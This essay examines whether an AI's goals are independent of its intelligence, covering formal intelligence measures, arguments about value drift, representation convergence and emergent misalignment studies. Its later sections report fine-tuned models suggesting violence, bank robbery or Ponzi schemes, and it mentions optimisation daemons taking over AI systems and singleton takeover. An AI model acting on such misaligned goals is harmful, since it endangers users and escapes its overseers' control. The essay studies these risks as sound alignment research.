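Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, offer a measure of intelligence for goals about the world. They drop the boundary between agent and environment by treating the agent as a program stored in the world, which runs it and can overwrite or destroy it. A tester scores an initial program by the expected utility of everything that happens afterwards.

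One of their examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. The agent begins as a small square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and break the heart, so a good program must avoid them. The tester could instead define utility as the number of live cells in the whole grid. Both utilities depend on the actual state of the grid, so a false image of an intact heart would not raise the agent's score.

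The tester chooses the utility function, and Orseau and Ring note that the best program need not represent it at all, just as a plant can survive without a concept of survival. So premise 1 of the objection, that an agent represents its final goal in the concepts of its world model, is false for some agents that would do well on this measure.

But the tester now has the problem that the agent avoided. To apply the measure, the tester must supply a utility function, a rule for discounting the future, and a distribution over possible worlds. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about that distribution. If the grid turned out to be a coarse description of something finer, the tester would also have to decide which finer patterns counted as a heart.

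### Goals about computations

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel try to deal with this in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Their agent considers many theories of physics, each with its own ontology, so they define its goal over computations rather than over the states of any one theory. The agent cares about which programs the universe is running and what those programs output.

Kosoy and Appel need a way to tell whether the universe is running a program. Suppose you don't know the answer to a long multiplication. If a calculator has worked it out, the digits on its screen depend on the answer, so the physical world contains information about it. If nothing in the world depends on the answer, you have no reason to think that anything is computing it. They turn this idea into a procedure called the bridge transform, which uses a theory about physics and computations to work out which computations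 are physically real.

To specify the goal of a diamond maximiser, a designer picks a theory of physics that has diamonds in it, such as classical chemistry, and writes a program that simulates it. If the agent later comes to believe in quantum fields, it checks whether those fields are running the simulation's computations for a history that contains diamonds. The agent can keep changing its theory of physics without anyone rewriting the goal.

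The designer still has to pick the theory that defines diamonds. Kosoy and Appel say that a definition from classical physics and one from quantum mechanics might agree in our universe but disagree in others, and that neither is the right one. In a comment, Kosoy explains that the framework handles changing ontologies by treating computations as the correct ontology. This is a substantial assumption that someone who cares about carbon itself might reject.

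Their measure of intelligence suits the family of agents with different utility functions better than Υ does. It takes a loss function, which works like a utility function with the sign reversed, and a pool of baseline policies, and finds the fraction of the pool that would do at least as well as the agent. The agent's score is the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction, so it scores 10 if the fraction is 1 in 1,024 and 20 if it is about 1 in a million. We could therefore give agent C, which only wants to keep a green lamp lit, a high score for keeping the lamp lit instead of a low one for ignoring rewards.

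Scores for different goals may not be comparable, though. If half the pool achieves some goal perfectly, no agent can score more than 1 on it. The score also depends on the prior over theories, and Kosoy calls finding the ultimate prior for general intelligence a big open problem.

The original framework also excludes some goals, because it requires that running more computations never makes things worse by the agent's standards. No world can then be worse than an empty one. Many people would disagree, and Kosoy and Appel admit that humans seem to have preferences that the framework can't represent. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* later offered new definitions that remove the requirement.

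| Measure | What the goal is about | What the tester supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Rewards in the percepts | A reference machine, which weights worlds and reward rules together |
| Goertzel | Histories of interaction | Separate weights for worlds and goals |
| Orseau and Ring | States of the world that contains the agent | A utility function, a discounting rule and a distribution over worlds |
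| Kosoy and Appel | Which computations the universe runs | A loss function, a prior and a pool of baseline policies |

### Does claim (a) survive?

Claim (a), that a definition of intelligence need not mention values, still holds if "values" means the agent's values. Whichever reference machine is used, neither the Legg–Hutter formula nor Goertzel's mentions what the agent wants.

A decathlon is similar. Its officials decide which ten events to include and how many points to give for each performance. If they gave more points for the shot put, stronger athletes would move up the rankings. The total would still measure athletic performance, and it still wouldn't show whether an athlete was competing for money or for love of the sport. But it wouldn't be the only correct measure of athleticism.

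The Legg–Hutter measure depends on the tester's judgement about which goals matter, because the tester has to choose a reference machine, even if that choice looks purely technical. A natural reference machine might one day remove the need for this judgement, but the people who have looked for one haven't found it.

The results also affect Armstrong's argument from AIXI for (b), the claim that a capable agent can have more or less any goal. He relied on AIXI being the best possible maximiser of any reward signal, up to a constant. With a dogmatic prior, an AIXI rewarded for making paperclips might make hardly any. His argument can survive this, because (b) only says that a capable agent with the goal can exist, so he needs only one prior that works well. But he has to choose that prior with some care, because he can't assume that AIXI will be good at making paperclips under every prior.

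## Can an agent be divided into a part that learns and a part that values?

If we put a utility function into AIXI's rule, the resulting agent divides neatly into a part that learns and a part that values, but it needs unlimited computing power. Taylor argues that agents with limited computing power don't divide so neatly.

### Between orthogonal and diagonal

Taylor places her obliqueness thesis between two rival views, strong orthogonality and diagonality. Strong orthogonality treats intelligence and values as axes at right angles, so that moving along one doesn't move an agent along the other. Diagonality holds that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

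Taylor wrote that definition herself because she couldn't find an exact one in the work of the philosopher Nick Land, whose view it is meant to capture. According to *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, Land thinks that agents under selection come to want things such as self-preservation and resources in themselves, not just as tools for achieving arbitrary ends, and that these drives converge on intelligence itself. He does not expect the result to be moral or kind to humans.

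According to the obliqueness thesis, orthogonality and diagonality are both false, because some parts of an agent change as it thinks more but don't converge on one answer. Taylor rejects diagonality because the standard theory of rational choice leaves open both the utility function and the probabilities of claims that nobody could ever test. If she had to give a number, she would say values are about 3 degrees from fully diagonal, and one reader guessed 60, but she admits it is unclear what the number measures.

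She has several arguments against strong orthogonality besides the one from ontological change.

### Bounded rationality

Perfect rationality takes too much computation in any complicated environment, so real agents have to approximate it. An unintelligent agent is likely to have inconsistent preferences, and an intelligent agent has a reason to fix the inconsistencies. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original drink and three pennies less. Taylor concludes that preferences become more like a consistent utility function as intelligence increases. Strong orthogonality would then be false, because high intelligence is awkward to combine with inconsistent values, as is low intelligence with perfectly consistent ones. She thinks even weak orthogonality is in doubt, since inconsistent values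 may limit how intelligent an agent can become.

This argument constrains the form of an agent's preferences, not their content. There are six ways to rank three drinks from best to worst, and nobody can use this trick to exploit an agent who holds any of them. Similarly, an agent can consistently prefer paperclips to staples or staples to paperclips. A defender of orthogonality could therefore add circular preferences to Armstrong's list of exclusions without weakening the thesis much, especially as it isn't clear that an agent with circular preferences has a goal at all.

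A reader asked Taylor why goals should depend on what an agent can compute, given that people often want things they can't achieve. She replied that an animal needs a fairly complex brain to have the values of a social animal, and that animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty. That seems right, but the dependence only goes one way. An agent may need to understand proofs to love them, but it can understand them without caring about them. Her reply is therefore close to Bostrom's caveat that unintelligent systems can't hold complicated motivations.

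### One set of choices, two sets of values

Taylor's next argument relies on what she calls belief/value duality. Suppose a street trader thinks tomorrow is equally likely to be sunny or rainy. Selling ice cream is worth 10 to her if it is sunny and 0 if it rains, while selling umbrellas is worth 0 if it is sunny and 8 if it rains. The expected values are 5 for ice cream and 4 for umbrellas, so she sells ice cream.

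We could also describe her by doubling the weight of the sunny world, which makes its probability 2/3, and halving all the utilities in that world.

| Description | Chance of sun | Ice cream if sunny | Umbrellas if rainy | Expected value of ice cream | Expected value of umbrellas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Reweighted | 2/3 | 5 | 8 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

Both expected values have fallen by a third, so she still sells ice cream. In general, we can multiply the weight of each world w by any positive number k(w) and divide the utilities in that world by the same number. If K is the total of the new weights, then

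Σ [P(w) · k(w) / K] · [U(w) / k(w)] = (1/K) · Σ P(w) · U(w)

Every action's expected value changes by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. In the trader's case K is 1.5.

The trick only works if the description of each outcome includes which world the agent is in. "Ten pounds on a sunny day" can have half the utility of "ten pounds on a rainy day", but if the outcome is just "ten pounds", it must have the same utility in both worlds.

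Economists have struggled with this problem for decades. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, adapts an example from letters between Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage. A man is paralysed, and his wife privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Suppose money would be worth twice as much to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. She would then bet as if his chance of recovery were about 18%, because (0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.18. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would wrongly conclude that she believed his chance was about 18%.

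Tsakas has a way around this. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial and has a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he was given, so her bets on that question reveal her beliefs about it. Suppose she puts the chance of a placebo at 25% if he recovered and 56.25% if he didn't. These figures average out to the 50% she was told only if she puts his overall chance of recovery at 20%. His chance of recovery on the placebo is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5, or 10%. Since a placebo does nothing, 10% was also the chance of recovery she gave him before the trial. Her ordinary bets then show how much she values money if he recovers and if he doesn't.

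So the duality limits what we can learn from some kinds of choice, but a different set of choices can sometimes overcome that limit. Tsakas assumes, though, that the wife has an actual belief to discover. He reports that some theorists see no need for this assumption, since both descriptions predict her ordinary bets equally well.

Taylor uses the duality to argue that whatever is true of beliefs is probably true of values. Hardly anyone thinks that beliefs are independent of intelligence, so she finds it unlikely that values are. She considers this argument weaker than her one from bounded rationality.

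Suppose the trader hears a weather forecast that is three times as likely before a rainy day as before a sunny one. On the original description, the chance of sun falls to 1/4, and the expected values become 2.5 for ice cream and 6 for umbrellas. On the reweighted description, the chance of sun falls to 2/5, and the expected values become 2 and 4.8. On both descriptions, she switches to umbrellas without changing her utility function. The duality means that an agent's values can be described in more than one way, but it doesn't imply that they will drift as the agent learns.

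The extra factor of 2 on the sunny world also remains after the forecast. The duality lets us replace a value with a bias in the agent's starting beliefs that evidence doesn't change, so the bias is just as stable as the value was. Taylor anticipates an objection like this, and doubts that beliefs really divide into a part that changes with reflection and a part that doesn't.

In the discussion of *probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski's post on the duality, one participant suggests that an agent can have an expected value for everything without having a utility function anywhere. Such an agent would have no separate part that values. But we can still distinguish, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does, between an agent's utilities, which depend partly on its beliefs, and the intrinsic utilities of the things it ultimately cares about. For example, a bad forecast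 makes a picnic less attractive to someone without changing how much they dislike getting wet.

Taylor also points out that Yudkowsky's example of aliens who pay for paperclips relies on the duality, because it replaces a desire for paperclips with a belief about payment. She thinks the example supports her view, since more intelligent people would revise that belief as they learned which aliens were honest. However, learning that the aliens are cheats would give people a reason to stop making paperclips, and an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could not discover anything equivalent. Taylor suggests making the belief more like a final value by imagining that the aliens will pay in the far future, perhaps in another universe. That helps, but mainly because evidence about the payment would be very hard to get, which makes the belief much less likely to change.

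### Changing your mind about what nobody can prove

Taylor's doubt about dividing beliefs comes largely from logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, but a real agent may be unsure whether a large number is prime, even though the answer follows from the rules of arithmetic. Logical induction handles this uncertainty by running a betting market in which a growing number of programs trade on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets on the ones it proves. A computer could run the algorithm in principle, but it would be far too slow to be practical.

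Some statements are undecidable, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute them. The market never settles bets on these, so one version of the algorithm might end up giving an undecidable statement a probability of 0.3 and another 0.8. Taylor sees this as evidence against diagonality.

But reasoning alone can change the probability of an undecidable statement, even though nobody will ever find out whether the statement is true. Suppose the market gives a probability of 0.7 to an undecidable statement X and 0.5 to another statement Y, and the prover then shows that X implies Y. Y must now be at least as probable as X, so the market has to raise the probability of Y, lower that of X, or do both. If a designer adds symbols to represent the utility of various outcomes, the market's probabilities for statements about utility will shift in the same way. Taylor concludes that it is hard to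 pick out a value-like part of an advanced agent that reflection doesn't change.

Whether this is a change of values depends on how the symbols get their meaning. Suppose an agent's goal is to put £100 in whichever of ten boxes, numbered 0 to 9, matches the millionth digit of pi. At first it gives each box a 10% chance, and after a long calculation it is certain which box is right. Its estimates have changed but its goal hasn't, because the definition of pi had already fixed the answer. If the axioms leave utility partly undefined, however, the designer never gave the agent a definite goal. The market's estimates then help determine what the agent pursues, and more thinking can change those estimates.

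Taylor could fairly reply that most goals are like that, as Petersen's question about useless paperclips suggests. Her argument is strongest for goals that start out vague, and it is about a single algorithm. She adds that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who developed the algorithm, tried and failed to reinterpret it as ordinary Bayesian updating. Success would have made it more plausible that a designer could specify a fixed starting point in advance. Their failure is some evidence for her view, though somebody might still succeed.

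### Noticing symmetries

Taylor observes that people who think hard about their values often notice symmetries and adjust their values to fit. For example, someone who would give £50 to save a child nearby but nothing to save one abroad might look for a difference that justifies this and find none. She expects a superintelligence to notice many more symmetries than we do. She finds it hard to see how such an adjustment could consist only of learning new facts while the underlying values stay the same.

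That interpretation is plausible in some cases, because the donor may have cared about children all along and never thought about the ones abroad. But even if Taylor is right that the donor's values have changed, noticing a symmetry only changes the values of an agent that already wants to treat similar cases alike. A paperclip maximiser can see that staples and paperclips are both bits of bent wire, and that no deep principle favours paperclips. It can still want only paperclips without making any mistake in prediction or planning. Taylor's evidence comes from humans, and the people who spend their time on such arguments may already be unusually fond of consistency.

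Taylor's last evidence is about systems whose parts don't stay separate. When a designer builds an AI that searches through a huge number of programs, the search may find one that is itself an agent with different aims, and that takes over the system. Such a program is called an optimisation daemon. Taylor infers that the obvious ways to split an agent into beliefs and values will fail if the agent has enough computing power. One reader was confident that designers could build something like an immune system against daemons, but this is still only a hope. If Taylor is right, designers have a serious problem, but daemons don't show that values depend on intelligence, since a daemon could itself be a capable agent with an arbitrary goal.

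Human brains don't cleanly separate learning from valuing either. People acquire values partly through language and argument. Someone who says he helps others because it makes him happy can later come to say he wants to be happy so that he can help others, while behaving much as before.

### Do better concepts lead to simpler goals?

The obliqueness thesis doesn't predict where an agent's goals will end up. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argues that they will become simpler. A good theory replaces a long list of observations with a few principles, so an agent that understands more can compress its representations of the world. Goals are representations too, so he expects them to be compressed as well. He thinks the simplest goals would be something like filling the universe with copies of a tiny pattern that means nothing to humans, which people in the field call squiggle maximisation.

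Ngo later refined the part about compression, claiming that intelligence makes representations more systematic, even if it doesn't make the whole collection smaller. For example, a park ranger who knows thousands of facts about the local animals and then learns the theory of evolution won't forget the facts, because quick recall is useful, but she can now organise them under a few headings. He expects this to apply to goals too, partly because there is no sharp line between wanting something and believing that it would be good, and partly because an agent with many conflicting goals needs some principle for resolving the conflicts and dealing with new cases.

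A critic replied that Ngo had confused a simple goal with a simple description of a goal. Suppose an AI has to choose a number from 1 to 10, and its goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. After it learns about even numbers, it can represent the goal more briefly as "choose an even number", but it will accept the same five answers as before. The critic expects an AI that learns new concepts to reinterpret its goals as faithfully as possible, without making the goals themselves simpler.

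Ngo answered with the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. After learning the truth, this person could represent that goal faithfully only by keeping in mind a whole false physics and a conspiracy to fake the photographs from space. Ngo thinks the person would more naturally adopt a nearby goal that is simple in the new ontology, such as going into space or reaching one of the poles. He expects a weaker version of the same effect when a concept survives but becomes messy. For example, someone who wanted air and learned that it is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 1% argon would have to decide how far the proportions could vary, so it would be simpler to want gas.

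"Even" picks out exactly the same numbers as the old list, so nothing pushes the AI towards a different goal, while the edge of the Earth, like caloric, has no counterpart in the new ontology. Ngo's argument is therefore most convincing when there is no faithful translation. An agent that prefers air to other gases has a good reason not to simplify its goal, since it would expect to end up with less air if it did. To change the goal anyway, the pressure towards simplicity would have to be stronger than that reason, or work without the agent noticing.

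Another reader observed that dogs seem to have more complex goals than single-celled organisms, and humans more complex goals than dogs. Greater intelligence may compress each goal while making many new ones possible, so it's unclear whether an agent's goals would be simpler overall. Ngo says that orthogonality is about which agents are possible, while his argument is about which are likely.

### The price of keeping every goal available

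Beren (2023) argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that complete separation takes a great deal of computation. An AI that plans with a world model can have separate parts, like the route planner, and someone can swap its goal at any time, but it has to plan from scratch at every step. Many reinforcement learning systems avoid this by learning directly which action to take in each situation. That makes them much faster, but a system that has learned good actions for one reward may do very badly if the reward changes.

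Suppose a town has 1,000 junctions. A driver who only ever goes to the station can memorise one turn for each junction, about 1,000 in all. To get from any junction to any other this way, she would have to memorise about a million. She could instead carry a map, which takes up less memory, but then she has to work out a route for every trip. The station driver's knowledge doesn't divide into a part about roads and a part about wanting to reach the station, and she may never learn about streets that don't help her get there. Beren thinks both humans and deep learning systems are somewhere between memorising turns and planning with a map.

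A revised version of *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, meaning somebody could build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. Its argument concerns only runtime, whereas the orthogonality thesis, as several readers pointed out, is about design. A driver who specialises in the hospital has no more to memorise than one who specialises in the station, so the extra demands of flexibility don't make any particular goal harder to pursue.

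Critics of orthogonality usually worry that becoming more capable will change an agent's goals. Beren describes the reverse effect in specialised systems, where changing the goal makes the agent less capable because most of what it has learned is useful only for the old goal.

### Which goals would survive competition?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, argues that some goals would handicap an agent more than others. As physics improves, a paperclip maximiser has to keep translating between its latest theory and a human-scale idea of bent wire. It also has to keep treating paperclips as its final goal after realising that it got the goal by accident in training, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. According to the essay, it might then lose to rivals that want intelligence or power for its own sake.

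How much this matters depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose the paperclip maximisers and their rivals start with equal resources. The rivals' resources grow by 10% a year, but the maximisers' grow by 9.9% because translation slows their growth. The maximisers will still have 29% of the total after 1,000 years, but only about one part in 9,000 after 10,000 years.

The competition could also end early if one agent defeats all the others and becomes what AI theorists call a singleton. The essay's author calls this the real crux, and answers that a singleton would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for new threats. But a singleton could do all that just to make paperclips. The author accepts that an agent can use intelligence without valuing it for its own sake, but bets that such agents will be less stable over time than agents that do value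 it that way.

One reader on the LessWrong forum also objected that he knew his values were a by-product of evolution and cared about them anyway, so an AI could know that its goal was an accident of training and keep pursuing it. Another pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, so in some environments huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves quickly might beat sophisticated ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us to control the universe, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt.

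The most basic objection was that nobody denies the essay's claim that competition favours some goals over others. According to the objection, strong orthogonality is about how hard it would be for someone who deeply understood intelligence to design a mind with a given goal, even in a universe with no competitors. That seems to be the right reading of Yudkowsky's thesis, and it makes most of the essay irrelevant to it. However, a paperclip maximiser alone in the universe would still have to translate its goal whenever its theory of physics changed, so the difficulty of translation does bear on strong orthogonality.

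### Values as a filter

Heylighen (August 2026) argues that a capable agent can't keep its values separate from its knowledge, and begins the argument with evolution. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the berry kills it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection. The taste is a value, since the animal dislikes it, but it is also a prediction that the berry will make the animal ill. Heylighen thinks perception in general works like this. It picks out dangers and opportunities and ignores nearly everything else, so an organism relies on its values to tell what is relevant.

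Without such a filter, an agent would have far too many possibilities to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves per turn, and Heylighen takes a game to last about 60 turns, so there are roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences. A language model writing a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10^2000 possible answers. Heylighen says language models avoid this problem by going straight to plausible continuations, and that what is plausible reflects the values of the people who wrote the training text. He is sure that a language model asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production would never suggest using people as raw material.

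His figures show that no agent can examine every possibility, whatever it values. Chess programs can't examine every sequence of moves either, but they beat the best human players. They use rough evaluations of positions to decide which moves are worth considering, and these evaluations serve only the goal of winning. Heylighen would say that such shortcuts don't carry over easily to other domains. But a broad sense of what is relevant can also serve someone else's ends. An experienced defence lawyer can see at once what matters in a case, and she uses this ability for clients whose aims she may not share.

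Heylighen makes a good case that a capable agent needs many rough evaluations to guide its attention. To show that a capable paperclip maximiser is impossible, he would also have to show that these evaluations can't all be means to making paperclips. His prediction about language models is a separate claim, which researchers can test by observing what trained models do.

### Impossible, costly or unlikely

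These arguments support conclusions of different strengths. A critic can refute (b), the claim that a capable agent can have any goal, only by showing that some combination of goal and capability is impossible. Refuting (c), the claim that no goal is harder to combine with capability than another, requires only showing an added difficulty that is greater for some goals than for others. Refuting (d), the claim that an agent's goal stays the same as its capability grows, requires showing that a single agent's goal changes as it becomes more capable. None of the arguments affects (a), which is only about definitions.

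| Argument | Most it supports | Claim it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | Inconsistent preferences are a handicap | (c), but only for inconsistent preferences |
| Belief/value duality | Some choices fit several sets of values | None |
| Logical induction | Reasoning alone can change a vague goal | (d) |
| Symmetries | Agents that care about consistency may revise their values | (d), for those agents |
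| Compression | Goals that translate badly tend to give way to simpler ones | (d) |
| Cost of flexibility | One agent can't cheaply keep every goal available | None |
| Selection | Some goals cost more to keep and tend to lose | (c), through the cost of translation |
| Values as a filter | No agent can evaluate every outcome | (b), if the filters have to be final goals |

Only Heylighen's argument and Taylor's passing doubt about inconsistent values are meant to show that something is impossible. The argument from selection is mostly about which agents are likely to exist after a long competition, and none of the four claims is about that. A forecaster may still care more about that question than about any of those claims. Taylor says that forecasters should pay more attention to strong orthogonality than to weak, because they need to know which combinations of intelligence and values tend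 to occur.

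## Do values change with capability in trained AI systems?

Experiments can help show which combinations of intelligence and values tend to occur. Researchers can't read a neural network's goal directly, as they could read the route planner's "fastest" or "least fuel" setting. They infer a model's concepts from its internal activity, and its values from its answers and actions. Both methods are indirect, so a result that looks like a change of values often has another explanation.

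### Will capable systems share our concepts?

The objection is most worrying if a machine's concepts become unrecognisable as it learns. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has features that lead almost any learner to similar concepts. If it is true, a machine that knew far more than we do would still have something close to our concept of a tree, so a goal about trees would still refer to trees.

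The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that it is more plausible that AGI would replace some of our concepts than others. Physicists have replaced their basic concepts several times since ancient Greece, but our concept of a dog has hardly changed, and there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features we already use. A third group of concepts depends on a purpose. Without the game of chess, nobody would call a piece of wood a pawn, so a machine that didn't play chess would have no reason to invent the concept. Paperclips are hard to place because we can see them as easily as dogs, but have little reason to single them out without paper to hold together.

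Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a more precise result about when a concept must have a counterpart in someone else's world model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The agents may explain what they see with different latent variables, the inferred parts of their world models. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whatever latent he uses. She has this guarantee if and only if her latent, Λ, meets two conditions:

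- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, temperature is approximately a natural latent. We can measure it in any small region, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in another region some distance away.

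Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, so it must account for everything the two regions have in common, including their temperature, however strange his theory of gases is. To see why Alice also needs redundancy, suppose X₁ and X₂ are single rolls of a loaded die and her latent is the die's bias. Bob could use the first roll itself as his latent, because anyone who knows the first roll learns nothing more about the second by seeing the first again. But nobody can work out the bias from one roll. If X₁ and X₂ are batches of 500 rolls, either batch gives a good estimate of the bias, and the guarantee approximately holds.

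The theorem allows for small errors. In one example, Carol tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether most were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. She will usually get the same answer both times, unless the coin is nearly fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch has about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer, averaged over all possible biases. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

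The theorem gives a mathematical reason to expect that a better theory of heat will still contain something that corresponds to warmth, which helps goals about things like temperature carry over to the new theory. But Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist, and the guarantee covers only the parts of the world about which the two agents make the same predictions. An agent often replaces its world model because the old one predicted badly. The route planner replaced its petrol-only model because that model couldn't predict a hybrid car's consumption, so the theorem does not guarantee that "fuel" has a counterpart in the new model.

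### Are neural networks converging?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks become more alike internally as they grow, because they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which we can picture as a point in space. If the hypothesis is right, large networks will arrange these points in similar ways, even if one was trained on photographs and another only on text.

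*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the original test with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. One measure takes an image and its caption, then counts how many of the ten images nearest to that image in the vision model correspond to the ten captions nearest to that caption in the language model. Two unrelated models would match about 1% of the time. Other measures compare the arrangement of all the images with that of all the captions at once.

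Gröger and colleagues show that size alone can raise these scores. When networks use more numbers per input, the measures of overall arrangement show some similarity even between unrelated networks. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

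To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, and recalculate the score each time. They then set the zero point at a score that shuffled data rarely exceeds. For example, if the real score is 0.6 and the zero point is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.2.

After this correction, most of the evidence for overall convergence disappears. On one standard measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models falls from 0.86 to 0.45. On the measure that counts matching neighbours, it stays at about 0.85. More capable models are therefore more similar in which things they represent as most alike, but not in how far apart they represent them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

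Other researchers are still debating what converges. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests give conflicting results because some use stricter criteria for similarity than others. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that hardly anyone has tested the hypothesis on models that predict the results of actions, which are the models that matter most for an agent with a goal.

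The language models in Gröger and colleagues' main test came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which are much weaker than today's best systems. Their results can't show whether concepts keep converging in systems well above human ability, where Taylor expects paperclips to look like an unnatural category.

### What convergence would do for a goal

If capable systems converge on similar concepts, people can better predict how a machine will reinterpret its goal. They could study the concepts of several existing models and expect a stronger one to group things in roughly the same way. This would weaken Totschnig's claim that an AI's future understanding of its goal is too unpredictable for people to control.

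Convergence wouldn't make the goal immune to change, though. Two networks may agree that a staple is one of the nearest things to a paperclip, but that doesn't settle whether to count staples. Converging systems would also give up the same mistaken concepts. If every sufficiently capable physicist concludes that there is no caloric, every agent that wanted caloric will lose its target, and convergence only makes this easier to foresee.

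Two agents can share a concept without sharing an attitude to it. A burglar and a locksmith, for example, may have almost identical concepts of a lock. Researchers therefore have to study values directly to find out whether capable systems share them as well.

### Changing behaviour while capability stays the same

Betley and colleagues accidentally found a way to change a model's values. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws. Fine-tuning gives an already trained model further training on a smaller set of examples. According to later researchers, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

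In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. A copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme when someone asked for quick ways to make money. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

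These results seem to show that training can change a model's values without changing what it can do, but fine-tuning may also make a model less capable. A model that gives dangerous medical advice might have forgotten some medicine. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured behaviour and capability separately in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on questions outside the area of the training data. They tested capability on science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

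Their score for each behaviour is the increase in its rate as a fraction of the largest increase possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model behaved badly 10% of the time before fine-tuning and 37% of the time afterwards, the shift is 0.27 / 0.9, or 0.3. The table shows averages over all the datasets. "Coherence" is the share of answers that made sense.

| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherence (points) |
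|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B. All four models behaved much worse afterwards, while their capability scores moved by less than two points. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on good answers to the same questions, and their behaviour barely changed. So the content of the answers caused the change in behaviour, not fine-tuning itself.

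The separation isn't perfectly clean, because every model that shifted substantially also gave far more incoherent answers. Domingues and colleagues scored behaviour only on the coherent answers and regard the loss of coherence as a side effect of fine-tuning. But an agent that gives incoherent answers a quarter of the time is less capable in practice, whatever it scores in arithmetic. Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences between models may be chance.

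The table shows no clear relationship between a model's size and how easily it becomes misaligned. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, but this doesn't show that newer models have more stable values. The fine-tuning method adjusted a smaller part of Qwen3.8-27B than of the others, which may be why that model barely changed.

### Separable from capability, entangled with each other

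Emergent misalignment modestly supports (b), the claim that a capable agent can have any goal. If these models' kind of intelligence required decent values, training that made their behaviour worse should also have made them much worse at arithmetic and science. Fine-tuning can evidently change how language models behave while leaving most of their knowledge in place, though Heylighen may be right that they initially absorb human values along with human knowledge.

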